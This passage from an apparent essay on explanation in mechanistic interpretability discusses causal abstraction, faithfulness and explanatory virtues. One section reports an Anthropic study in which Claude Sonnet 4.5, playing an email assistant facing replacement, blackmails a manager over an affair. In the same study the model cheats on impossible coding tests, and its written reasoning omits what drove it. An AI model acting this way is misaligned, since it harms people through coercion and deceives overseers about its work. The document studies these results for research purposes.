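The inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ stand for the two shapes, and *x*₃ and *x*₄ for the two faces. Each is 0 or 1 (say, 1 for a diamond or a smile). The output *y* is 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Two diamonds, a smile and a frown give the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0. Then *u*₃ is 1, the other three units are 0, and *y* is 1, so the network answers "no".

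A mechanistic explanation of this answer traces the steps: the faces differed, which made *u*₃ equal to 1, which made the second term of the sum equal to 1. A functional explanation describes the job of a part. Together, *u*₃ and *u*₄ indicate whether the faces match, which the last step needs to compare the pairs. A teleological explanation of the same units is that the designers included them to detect mismatched faces. In a trained network, the equivalent claim would be that training kept certain weights because detecting mismatches reduced the loss.

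The differences show up when a unit breaks. Suppose *u*₄ is stuck at 0 and the network receives two diamonds, a frown and a smile. All four units are then 0, as they would be for matching faces, and the network wrongly answers "yes". The mechanistic explanation accounts for this output as well as any other, but it doesn't classify the output as a failure. The teleological explanation does, because the two units are supposed to detect every mismatch and they missed this one.

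The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that we can analyse any information-processing machine at three levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply them to neural networks:

| Marr's level | Question | Answer for the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the goal of the computation, and why is it appropriate? | To tell whether the two pairs are alike |
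| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps achieve it? | Compare within each pair, then compare the results |
| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | Multiplications and additions on a chip |

Functional explanations mostly belong on the algorithmic level, where each state has a role in a procedure. Teleological explanations fit the computational level best, but only loosely. Marr's computational level concerns why a computation suits a task, which we can know without knowing how the machine came to perform it. But an explanation by etiological function depends on that history.

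Interpretability researchers rarely work on the bottom level, though one might expect mechanistic explanations to belong there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that we already know the implementation but lack an account of the algorithm.

### The case for mechanisms

In 2021, Goh and colleagues found that the image model CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, use this case to argue for studying mechanisms. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted the mistake. A saliency map could have highlighted the label but would not have explained why CLIP relied on it. The explanation was that some of CLIP's neurons responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and anyone who knew this could have predicted the mistake.

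Kästner and Crook want researchers to study complex networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers split a capacity into simpler ones (decomposition), find the parts responsible for each (localisation) and, if possible, rebuild the capacity from those parts (recomposition). Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The team made synthetic images that strongly activated each neuron in the first five layers, grouped the neurons by what they responded to, and traced the connections back from the neurons that seemed to detect curves. They found that simple edge filters feed into detectors for short lines, which feed into detectors for longer lines and rough curves, which feed into the curve detectors.

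The researchers then considered a rival explanation, that these neurons detected only certain curved objects, rather than curves in general. They tested the neurons on artificial curves and found that changing their colour and fill made no difference. Finally, one of them set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the proposed algorithm, and its curve detectors responded much as the originals did. This is strong evidence for the proposed algorithm, because a wrong account would probably have produced a network that behaved differently. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the team could describe what it does in a few sentences.

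Kästner and Crook hope to use these methods to find a network's "functional organisation", meaning the organised activities of its functionally relevant parts. Their mechanistic explanations therefore already contain functional ones. Olah's team could distinguish the curve circuit from the rest of the network only by what it does, because nothing in the network's design marks it as a unit.

Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* brings the styles of explanation even closer together. Some philosophers accept an explanation as mechanistic only if it covers every relevant part, down to the physical components. Accounts of neural networks fail this test because they describe mathematical operations and leave out the hardware. Rabiza calls them "mechanism sketches", a term from Piccinini and Craver for functional analyses that omit some structural details. On this view, a functional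 explanation is an incomplete mechanistic one. Rabiza also describes networks as "teleofunctional mechanisms", whose purpose is to compute according to certain rules, so researchers can ask whether each part does what it should.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish mechanistic explanation from "telic" explanation, which appeals to a purpose. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that concern the model itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the model, trace a continuous chain of causes, and could turn out to be false. They don't reject other kinds of explanation, and they admit that mechanistic explanation has limits. For example, an account of one model may not explain what a group of models does when they work together and use outside tools.

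### When a network implements an algorithm

Olah and colleagues could check their algorithm by rebuilding it, which is rarely feasible for a large model. The theory of causal abstraction offers a more general test and states precisely what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. For the task with two pairs, the proposed algorithm is

*B*₁ = 1 if the shapes match, otherwise 0

*B*₂ = 1 if the faces match, otherwise 0

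*C* = 1 ("yes") if *B*₁ = *B*₂, otherwise 0

To connect it to the network, researchers need a translation, τ, from the network's states to the algorithm's. In the small network, *B*₁ is 1 when *u*₁ = *u*₂, *B*₂ is 1 when *u*₃ = *u*₄, and *C* is 1 when *y* = 0. They also need a rule, ω, that matches interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if, for every intervention *i* that the rule covers,

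τ(network's states after *i*) = algorithm's states after ω(*i*)

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the change and then running the algorithm.

A typical test copies values from one run to another. Suppose the first run has two diamonds and two smiles, for which the network answers "yes". Researchers then copy *u*₃ = 1 and *u*₄ = 0 into it from a second run, which has a smile and a frown. In the algorithm, this changes *B*₂ to 0 and leaves *B*₁ at 1, so the answer should become "no". In the network, *y* becomes 1, which also means "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the algorithm and the network agree.

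The parts of a trained network are rarely so easy to match with an algorithm. When researchers trained a network on a version of this task, they couldn't find groups of units that corresponded to *B*₁ and *B*₂. They found a match after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same activations with a different set of directions. A rotation is a modest change, but the definition allows much stranger ones.

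Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with another circuit, which computes only two values from the pictures: whether the first pair matches, and the final answer. It has no separate value for the second pair, but a translation can recover *B*₂ because these two values are equal exactly when the second pair matches. The circuit then also implements the original algorithm, as long as interventions may change how it computes its values and not just the values themselves. Many people would deny that this circuit compares the second pair.

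### Why almost any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. Under certain conditions, for any algorithm that gives the same answers as a network, there is a translation under which the network implements that algorithm. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that the network solves the task, has enough units to hold the algorithm's values, gives different inputs different activations in every layer, and can still produce every possible output from any layer.

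Roughly, this is because a flexible translation can work like a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the table can assign to each activation the values the algorithm would have at that stage. It can also supply an activation that leads to the required output for each combination of values that a swap could create. The table doesn't have to reflect anything about how the network normally gets from activation to output.

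Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can find such translations in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to Juana. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names. The most flexible translations matched this algorithm in 100% of swaps even in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they can't solve the task. The translations had learned the task instead, and they matched poorly when the test sentences contained names missing from their training data.

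The theorem does not apply when translations are limited to rotations and similar linear maps. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps matched the algorithm better as the model learned the task, as they should. But the restriction assumes that models store information linearly, which may not always be true. Even linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model answered correctly, so the maps themselves may have learned part of the task.

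Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and count all these cases as implementation, but they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. We usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, not just to account for a fixed list of outputs. For example, if a child solves the task by comparing the pictures within each pair, we would expect the child to also succeed with arrows that point up or down. A translation that works like a lookup table gives us no basis for that prediction.

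They also stress that Sutter and colleagues found these translations hard to learn. In the main experiments, however, the translation was hard to learn for only one of the four algorithms, the one that begins by copying an entire input. Researchers therefore can't rely much on this difficulty to keep them from accepting a bad translation. A better safeguard is to test the translation on kinds of input that they did not use to find it.

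The result weakens a common argument for mechanistic explanation, which is that it reveals what is really happening inside a model while other kinds of explanation are interpretations. Researchers working at Marr's algorithmic level also have to choose among descriptions that fit the same network, partly by simplicity and predictive success.

### What functions and purposes add

The functional explanation that *u*₃ and *u*₄ indicate whether the faces match would still hold after many changes to the network. It would apply to the new units if the designers replaced these two with a single unit that computes the absolute difference between *x*₃ and *x*₄, or if retraining spread the same information over a hundred units. The mechanistic explanation would have to be rewritten each time. Functional explanations are also shorter, because they leave out details that make no difference to the function.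 Rabiza notes that physical details seldom matter for judging whether an algorithm succeeds. They do matter when speed is important, as in a self-driving car whose processor may be too slow to recognise an obstacle in time.

It is also hard to say that a network has malfunctioned without specifying its function. Geiger and colleagues imagine a trained network that follows the algorithm for the two pairs on every input but one. On that input, the network is in the internal state that normally goes with matching faces, although the faces differ. A second algorithm, with an exception built in for this input, fits the network perfectly, so by that standard the network did not malfunction.

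We can therefore call the output a mistake only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons to prefer it. The simpler algorithm may predict future behaviour better, or the larger system may treat the odd output as an error and tend to correct it. Another reason, a teleological one, is that training rewarded the correct answer or that people built the network to give it. Theories of content that use functions to explain what a state represents depend on the same choice between standards.

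### Where functions and purposes mislead

People can easily invent purposes for a model's internal states. For example, someone who sees a neuron respond to curves might say that it is for recognising wheels. Nobody designed the neuron, so this claim needs evidence about training, such as signs that the neuron's connections grew stronger because they helped the network classify cars. Without such evidence, saying that a state is for X often means only that it does X and that X sounds useful.

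The same behaviour can also fit several functions. Before Olah's team tested artificial curves, their observations fitted both "detects curves" and "detects certain curved objects". In the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues considered one algorithm that compares each pair separately and another that compares only the first pair and then computes the answer in one step. The two algorithms always give the same answers, so we can't tell from a network's answers alone whether it has a state whose job is to indicate that the second pair matches.

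Finally, functional explanations tend to predict poorly in unfamiliar conditions. "This part of CLIP recognises apples" might have been a fair summary for ordinary photographs, but it would not have predicted the mistake CLIP made with paper labels. "Responds to a thing or to its written name" is also a functional description and would have predicted the mistake, but researchers found that description by examining the neurons, so a functional explanation may be only as reliable as the investigation behind it.

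### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied the functional style to a far larger system in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They looked for states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had the model write short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, and told it not to use the word or its direct synonyms. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards. An emotion's vector is the average over its stories minus the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral dialogues, because these sometimes affected the results.

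Several checks suggest that the vectors track more than vocabulary. In one, a user reports having taken some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller, and only the number changes. As the dose rises to dangerous levels, activation along the "afraid" vector increases just before the model answers. In another, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and scored each activity by how strongly the model preferred it. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about some of the activities raised their scores by 212 points on average, while steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. For comparison, before steering, helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583 and being trusted with something important scored 2465.

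The most striking results concern misbehaviour. In one test, the model acts as an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the manager in charge, Kyle, is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model for this test, because the final version too often recognised it as a test. Another test asks the model to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The model can pass only by exploiting a regularity in the test lists, which gives wrong results on other lists. For both tests, the researchers steered with vectors 5% as long as a typical activation:

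| | No steering | Towards "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" | Away from "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmails Kyle | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheats on the adding task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated in about 70% of runs when steered twice as strongly towards "desperate", and in about 5% when steered equally strongly away from it.

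Sofroniew and colleagues summarise their results by saying that the model has "functional emotions". They mean that it behaves in ways modelled on how people act under the influence of an emotion, and that this behaviour depends on internal representations of emotion concepts. They stress that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. But "functional" can mean several things, and the evidence for each is different.

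The steering results support attributing a role function to the "desperate" state, which contributes to the model's tendency to take extreme measures under pressure. The reductions to 0% suggest that the state was already contributing before steering increased it. Without steering, the versions of the blackmail prompt that led to more blackmail also had higher "desperate" activations, though only six versions were compared. Steering towards either "sad" or "happy" reduced blackmail, so the effect isn't due to unpleasant emotions in general.

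Summarizing the results as "negative emotions cause blackmail" would therefore be wrong, and even a single emotion's effect can vary with the strength of steering. Slight steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning then contained few moral reservations. These results help describe the role of each state, but they also show that the ordinary meaning of an emotion word is a poor guide to what steering will do.

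The evidence for an etiological function is weaker. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training on human writing favours emotion concepts because what people say next often depends on how they feel, and that later training may have adapted these concepts to guide the assistant's actions. Both ideas are plausible. The vectors show broadly similar activations in the model before its chatbot training, which is evidence that the representations come from that earlier stage. But this doesn't show that training kept them because of a particular effect. Showing that would take a study of copies of the model saved during training.

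The "desperate" state has no deployment function in the blackmail scenario, because nobody deploys an assistant to commit blackmail. The "loving" vector may have one. It becomes more active when the model is about to answer a distressed user, and if the state helps the model reply kindly, it contributes to something people want from an assistant. But steering towards "loving" also made the model more likely to encourage a user's delusions, so the same state can both help and interfere with the system's purpose.

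The study offers only parts of a mechanistic explanation. It shows, for instance, that early layers reflect the emotional tone of individual words and later layers incorporate context. The researchers have good evidence that the "desperate" state affects whether the model writes a threatening email, but they haven't traced the steps in between, and they say many other states are probably involved.

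Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, defends calling the model "desperate" on the grounds that the word refers to a measurable pattern of activity with known effects. This is a good defence of the word as a label for the pattern, but it does not justify assuming everything else that comes with human desperation. For example, a desperate person usually stays desperate for a while, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, with no convincing sign of a lasting emotional state.

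### Explanation by reasons

If a person had written Alex's email, we would probably explain it by their reasons: they believed they were about to lose their position, believed Kyle could prevent it, and wanted him to. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, because each combines an attitude, such as belief or desire, with a proposition, such as "Kyle can stop the replacement". In the 2025 paper *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we should try to explain AI systems in these terms too. As a long-term challenge, he proposes "thought logging", a running record of the propositional attitudes that matter to what a system does.

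Finding concepts is only part of that task. Suppose an investigator finds that the states for "affair", "Kyle" and "replacement" are all active. The investigator still doesn't know whether Kyle is having the affair or has just heard about someone else's, or whether the model treats the affair as real or as part of a story. Similarly, the "desperate" vector doesn't show what the desperation is about.

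*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) proposes connecting single neurons with propositions by measuring how strongly a neuron's activity supports a proposition, such as that a picture shows the digit 2. A reason in this sense is evidence for a conclusion, not a motive for an action. These scores could help explain why a classifier answered "2", but a motive for blackmail would also have to involve something like a goal.

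What a model writes before it acts can mislead readers about its reasons, even though Alex's written reasoning often mentions the replacement and the affair. In the coding test, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more often, but its written reasoning in one such run was methodical and contained no clear sign of emotion. The model noted that the test lists were regular, so a formula would be faster. That may well have been one of its reasons, but the model didn't mention the state that made it more likely to act on that reason.

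Explanations by reasons are probably best understood as higher-level functional explanations. A state counts as the belief that Kyle can stop the replacement partly because of what it does, such as leading the model to write to Kyle rather than to someone else. Explanations by reasons also resemble teleological explanations because they come with a standard. We can ask whether a belief is true and whether it is a good reason for what the model did.

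### Do the styles compete?

Much of the apparent disagreement is about labels. Kästner and Crook count the discovery of functional organisation as mechanistic work, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic explanation to exclude appeals to purpose. All four could accept three claims that answer different questions: that a state raises the rate of blackmail, that some chain of causes leads from the state to the blackmail email, and that training produced the state for some reason.

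These explanations can still conflict when one makes assumptions that another can test. Suppose someone explains Alex's behaviour by saying that desperation makes the model look harder for a way out. If researchers traced the steps and found that the "desperate" state mainly weakens the states that normally restrain the model, this functional explanation would be wrong, although steering would still have the same effect. Similarly, the claim that training favoured the state because it helps the model solve hard problems would be hard to defend if tests on copies of the model saved during training showed that the state had never improved performance on them.

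A developer who wants to prevent the blackmail needs more than one style of explanation. The functional results suggest weakening the "desperate" state. But if the state exists because it helps the model understand people in trouble, weakening it might make the model worse at helping a user who has just received an eviction notice. This is plausible because Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vector is active when the model reads Kyle's own panicked messages. Whether a developer can prevent the blackmail without making the model worse at helping such users depends on whether the two effects follow different paths through the network, which takes a mechanistic explanation to establish.

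## What makes an explanation of a representation good

A developer with Claude's weights could record every multiplication and addition that led from the prompt to the blackmail email. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call such a record the "straightforward explanation" of a network's output. For the small network that compares two pairs of pictures, and an input of two diamonds, a smile and a frown, it is

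*u*₁ = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, *u*₂ = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0

*u*₃ = ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, *u*₄ = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0

*y* = ReLU(0 + 0 − 1 − 0) + ReLU(1 + 0 − 0 − 0) = 1

Every line of the record is true, no step is missing, and together the lines prove that this input leads to this output. The same kind of record for a language model would be just as true and complete, but it would have billions of lines, and nobody could learn from it why the model threatened Kyle or what would have stopped it.

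Some philosophers would still count it as an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that extra complexity can make an explanation harder to follow without making it any less of an explanation. On their view, a network's weights can act as scientific laws, and the input supplies the particular facts the laws apply to. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that nobody can check which weights produced an output, because many different settings would work equally well. This objection is weak when researchers have the weights, as they do for every open model. Páez also makes a much stronger objection, that scientific laws are general while a list of weights describes one custom-made object.

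Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the straightforward explanation, a record of the arithmetic, valid but not good. They compare explanations by their "explanatory virtues", which they collect from several traditions in the philosophy of science. The record is accurate, precise and free of contradictions, but it is extremely long, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define virtues as signs that an explanation is true. That definition must be incomplete, because the record is certainly true and still lacks several virtues. Some virtues must matter because of what people can do with an explanation.

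### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two versions. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it leads to the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness also concerns the steps in between. If we write the explanation as an algorithm, it implies some activation *s*ᵢ for each layer *i*, which we can compare with the model's actual activation *h*ᵢ. The explanation is explanatorily faithful, for a given range of inputs, to the extent that

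*s*ᵢ ≈ *h*ᵢ at every layer *i*

For the small network, the algorithm "compare the shapes, compare the faces, then compare the results" is faithful in both senses. The rival algorithm, "compare the shapes, then compute the answer in one step", also gets every answer right, but none of its steps corresponds to *u*₃ and *u*₄, so it is faithful only in the behavioural sense.

A claim that an explanation is faithful means little unless researchers state how they translated steps such as "the faces match" into activations, given Sutter and colleagues' result about flexible translations. Faithfulness also can't be the only standard, because the full record of the arithmetic matches the activations perfectly without being a good explanation.

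### What would have happened otherwise

A good explanation should also help people work out what the model would have done in other cases. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, follows the philosopher James Woodward in making this part of the definition of an explanation. To explain why a model *b* gave the output *b*(*X*₁) for the input *X*₁, we need a generalisation *G* such that

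*G*(*X*₁) = *b*(*X*₁) ± ε

*G*(*X*₂) = *b*(*X*₂) ± ε, for at least one input *X*₂ with *b*(*X*₂) ≠ *b*(*X*₁)

where ε is the error we are willing to accept. The rule has to be right about the actual case and about at least one case with a different output.

Suppose a baseball breaks a window. "Glass breaks when something hits it above a certain speed, and the ball was faster than that" meets the definition. "If the Earth had been much heavier, the window would not have broken" is also true, because the ball would have dropped to the ground first, but it doesn't meet the definition because it explains nothing to someone who can't supply the law of gravity.

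Counterfactual explanations of AI have the same weakness when they identify a change that would flip the output but give no rule. One image classifier labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but got it right when the shovel was red or blue. This shows that the colour mattered, but not whether a yellow car would cause the same mistake. A program called LORE produces rules for individual decisions, but they can leave gaps. In Buijsman's example, a model turns down a loan applicant with an income of 800. LORE gives a rule that covers this applicant and separately reports that an income above 900 would lead to approval, but neither covers an income of 850.

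Buijsman applies the definition to inputs and outputs, but it works equally well for internal states. The claim that an activation represents the subject as plural helps explain why BERT prefers "wave" if it comes with a rule for what BERT would prefer after the activation is edited from plural to singular. Neither a probe's accuracy nor a saliency map provides such a rule. Buijsman therefore does not count saliency maps as explanations, although they can lead people to one. For example, they can reveal that a classifier recognises a tench, a kind of fish, by the fingers around it, because nearly all the training photos show someone holding the fish.

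How widely an explanation applies also depends on which other cases researchers test. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped people predict the models' answers to altered questions, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

### Scope and simplicity

Many explanations meet this definition, and Buijsman calls the better ones deeper. One way to deepen an explanation is to use more abstract terms. For example, suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card is scarlet" is correct, but "because the card is red" is better, since it also covers crimson cards. But an explanation can be too abstract. If "stimulating" means red, edible, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to the cerebellum, then "because of something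 stimulating" covers even more pecks but is a worse explanation of this one.

Buijsman adds a condition of specificity to exclude such terms. A term is too general if it combines the factor that matters with others that could vary without making any difference. Offering the pigeon food while it is looking at a red card makes no difference, so "stimulating" is too general. This argument doesn't count against "red", because a card can't be scarlet and crimson at the same time.

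Specificity is more useful in explaining a single output than in describing a representation. For the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, "It detected a cat face" is the better explanation of its response to a photo of a cat. But someone who wants to predict its response to other images also needs to know that it responds to cars.

Depth also depends on accuracy and on breadth, the range of cases that an explanation covers. Buijsman includes other models among these cases. The classifier relies on fingers rather than the fish because fingers appeared with tench in the training photos, and relying on them was the easiest way to improve its accuracy. The same explanation applies to a recruitment system that rejects women for engineering jobs. It also suggests fixing the classifier by adding photos of tench without hands.

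Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure one kind of scope with a formula. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are observations and *E* is an explanation, then *E*'s co-explanation is

log₂ [*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *E*) / (*P*(*x*₁ | *E*) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | *E*))]

An explanation can be scored by how much better it predicts the observations together than one at a time. Suppose a model fails on two sentences, and one explanation is that a single state makes it fail on both or on neither, each with probability ½. Under this explanation, each failure has probability ½, and the probability of both is also ½. If the failures were independent, the probability of both would be ¼, so the score is log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit. The score is 0 for an explanation that treats the failures as unrelated. It is also 0 for the full record of the model's arithmetic, because that record makes each failure certain separately.

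A good explanation should be simple as well as broad in scope. Scope alone would favour some conspiracy theories, which can account for every odd fact and connect them all, but only with a great many extra assumptions. Researchers can measure simplicity in several ways, including parsimony, which is the number of things an explanation mentions, and conciseness, which is its length in bits. Suppose one sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from 5 items in a list of 1,000, and another rebuilds it equally well from 3 items in a list of a million. The second description is more parsimonious, but the first is more concise. Picking out one item takes about 10 bits in the shorter list and 20 bits in the longer one, so if we ignore the strengths of the items, the first description takes about 50 bits and the second about 60.

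The choice of measure has practical effects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite earlier work in which judging sparse autoencoders by description length, instead of the number of active features, helped researchers avoid splitting features unnecessarily. It also gave them a principled way to decide how many features to include.

### Explanations that could fail

An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an example from the physicist David Deutsch about the seasons. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" is unfalsifiable because it fits any weather. In a Greek myth, the world turns cold once a year because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter. This is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes to the whole Earth at once, which is false. The myth is also arbitrary, because a different god with a different reason to be sad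 would explain the cold just as well. The real explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, correctly implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, and changing any of its details would stop it from explaining the seasons.

Deutsch calls explanations like the last one "hard to vary". In the formal version, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

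The full record of a network's arithmetic fails this standard, because a slight change to a single weight rarely affects performance.

The claim that a state represents a model's suspicion that it is being tested is falsifiable if investigators state in advance which prompts should activate the state. It stops being falsifiable if, whenever a predicted activation doesn't appear, they say the suspicion was present but their probe could not detect it.

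### Who is asking

Two people can ask the same question and need different answers. Someone who asks why BERT wrote "wave" may want to know why it didn't write "waves", in which case the answer concerns grammatical number, or why it didn't write "shout", in which case number is irrelevant. People rarely state the alternative they have in mind. In *Why someone asked `why'*, participants read short descriptions of events and judged which alternative a questioner was thinking of. What participants thought, in hindsight, could have happened instead predicted their choices better than what they had expected to happen or what was most similar to the actual outcome.

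An explanation should also depend on what the listener already believes. In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) propose a definition that starts from counterfactual explanations and adds the listener's prior belief in each fact an explanation could mention. Suppose two people ask why the classifier labelled a photo "tench". One has seen a saliency map and knows the fingers mattered, so she needs to hear about the training photos. The other collected the photos but assumes the classifier relies on the fish, so he needs to hear about the fingers.

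*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives a mathematical model of such conversations. It represents the listener's uncertainty as a probability distribution over causal situations, each combining a model of what causes what with a set of starting conditions. The speaker chooses a message by considering how a listener who took it literally would interpret it. The actual listener then interprets the message knowing that the speaker chose it this way.

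Mahon and colleagues argue that their definition helps show why language models' outputs are hard to explain well. Part of the difficulty is probably that most listeners have no prior beliefs about the relevant facts, such as how likely a certain direction is to be active in layer 30, or what would follow if it were. An explanation in terms of concepts gives listeners something to connect with what they know, but it may also bring in beliefs about human concepts that don't apply to the model.

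### How current methods score

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use their virtues to assess four interpretability methods:

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, which groups similar inputs or activations and assumes that the model treats each group alike | Falsifiable; fewer groups make it simpler | Usually inaccurate for complex models; identifies no causes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Falsifiable; one list of features serves many activations | Can be easy to vary, because some active features hardly affect the output |
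| Circuits, which are parts of a network that together perform a task | Falsifiable through interventions; identify causes | Rarely connect one circuit with another or appeal to general laws |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity together | Nobody yet knows how to scale them to much larger models |

Compact proofs test explanations that come from other methods. Researchers use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. One kind of proof runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. This proof corresponds to the straightforward explanation, and a better explanation makes a shorter proof possible.

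A larger version of the network for two pairs might have 100 possible pictures in each of the four positions. Testing every input would take 100 million runs. If researchers can show from the weights that the network compares each pair separately and then compares the two results, they need to check only 10,000 combinations for each pair and 4 combinations of results, or 20,004 cases. If this explanation were wrong, a proof based on it would fail or guarantee less.

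The table rates methods by what they reward, so it doesn't show whether a particular explanation is right. It also doesn't resolve conflicts between standards. For example, researchers want a circuit to behave like the full model, include everything relevant and include nothing else, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a circuit can't always do all three.

### When a false explanation helps

The most serious conflict is between faithfulness and intelligibility. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched everything the model computes would be the model itself.

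*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a case of this conflict. Language models had to explain their decisions by editing the input so that the decision would change. One kind of prompt, called "rationale-guided", led to edits that were smaller and closer to the evidence people would point to, but less faithful, meaning that they were worse at changing the model's decision. An evaluator who judged the explanations only by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less faithful ones.

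*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) defends simplified explanations against the charge that they are mere rationalisations. Its main example is LIME, a program that explains single outputs. If a classifier labels a photo "wolf", LIME greys out various parts of the photo and records how the classifier labels each altered version. It then fits a weighted sum of the photo's parts to these results, counting the versions most like the original most heavily. The parts with the largest weights form the explanation. Critics object that the classifier doesn't compute a weighted sum and that the sum sometimes gives a different answer from the classifier. They conclude that LIME gives people only the illusion of understanding.

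Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because scientists also learn from models that are strictly false. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but people who learn the law understand gases better. Similarly, to explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually.

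Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. They can make a model simple enough to grasp, show which factors hardly matter by setting them to zero, or remove real influences that would hide the pattern of interest. Fleisher argues that LIME's idealisations do all three. For example, LIME treats parts of a photo as irrelevant if small changes to them make little difference, although a drastic change might matter. Fleisher holds that people understand if they accept an explanation and can use its information about causes.

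This defence shows that a false explanation can provide understanding, but not that any particular one does. Fleisher concedes that plain mistakes can be simple too, that different methods often disagree about which features mattered for the same output, and that some methods can be deliberately manipulated. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) offers a framework for distinguishing idealisations from deceptive explanations and finds that failed idealisations are common in explainable AI. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) accepts that explanations made after the fact can give people some grasp of a model, but denies that they can provide explanatory understanding of it.

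Physicists also know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down, and have a more accurate equation for those cases. We similarly need to know when an explanation of a representation breaks down. "This direction in BERT represents gender" is an idealisation. Naowarat and colleagues found that much of the information about gender can lie outside the direction a probe finds. The idealisation does little harm if researchers only want to predict which biographies will score high along the direction, but it is dangerous if a company removes the direction and then promises that the model can't use gender.

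### "Black" or "mine"?

Researchers sometimes have to choose between two explanations that both look good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two studies that proposed incompatible mechanisms for what was apparently the same model. In a simpler case, researchers can read the same directions in Othello-GPT's activations as each disc's colour or as its ownership ("mine" or "yours").

The colour and ownership readings can both account for the moves that the network predicts, and both are falsifiable, because editing the activations on white's turn can distinguish them. The ownership reading is more faithful to the network's intermediate steps. The value along a disc's direction changes whenever the turn passes, even if the disc's colour doesn't, so the colour reading implies the wrong value on every second move.

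The colour reading makes all the right predictions if we add that the directions stand for black on black's turn and for white on white's turn, but only because this makes it the ownership reading in more words. We could remove the extra words without making it less accurate, so the amended reading is not hard to vary. The ownership reading is also simpler, because it needs only one rule for legal moves, while the colour reading needs one for each player.

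An explanation should also suit its listener, which favours describing the discs by colour. Someone watching a game sees black and white discs, and might ask why the network ruled out a certain move. "It treated the disc on D3 as black" answers this person better than an explanation in terms of "mine" and "yours", and it is correct as long as whoever gives it has accounted for whose turn it is. But a spectator who concluded that the same activation would also mean "black" on the next move would get the colour wrong.

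## Putting activations into words

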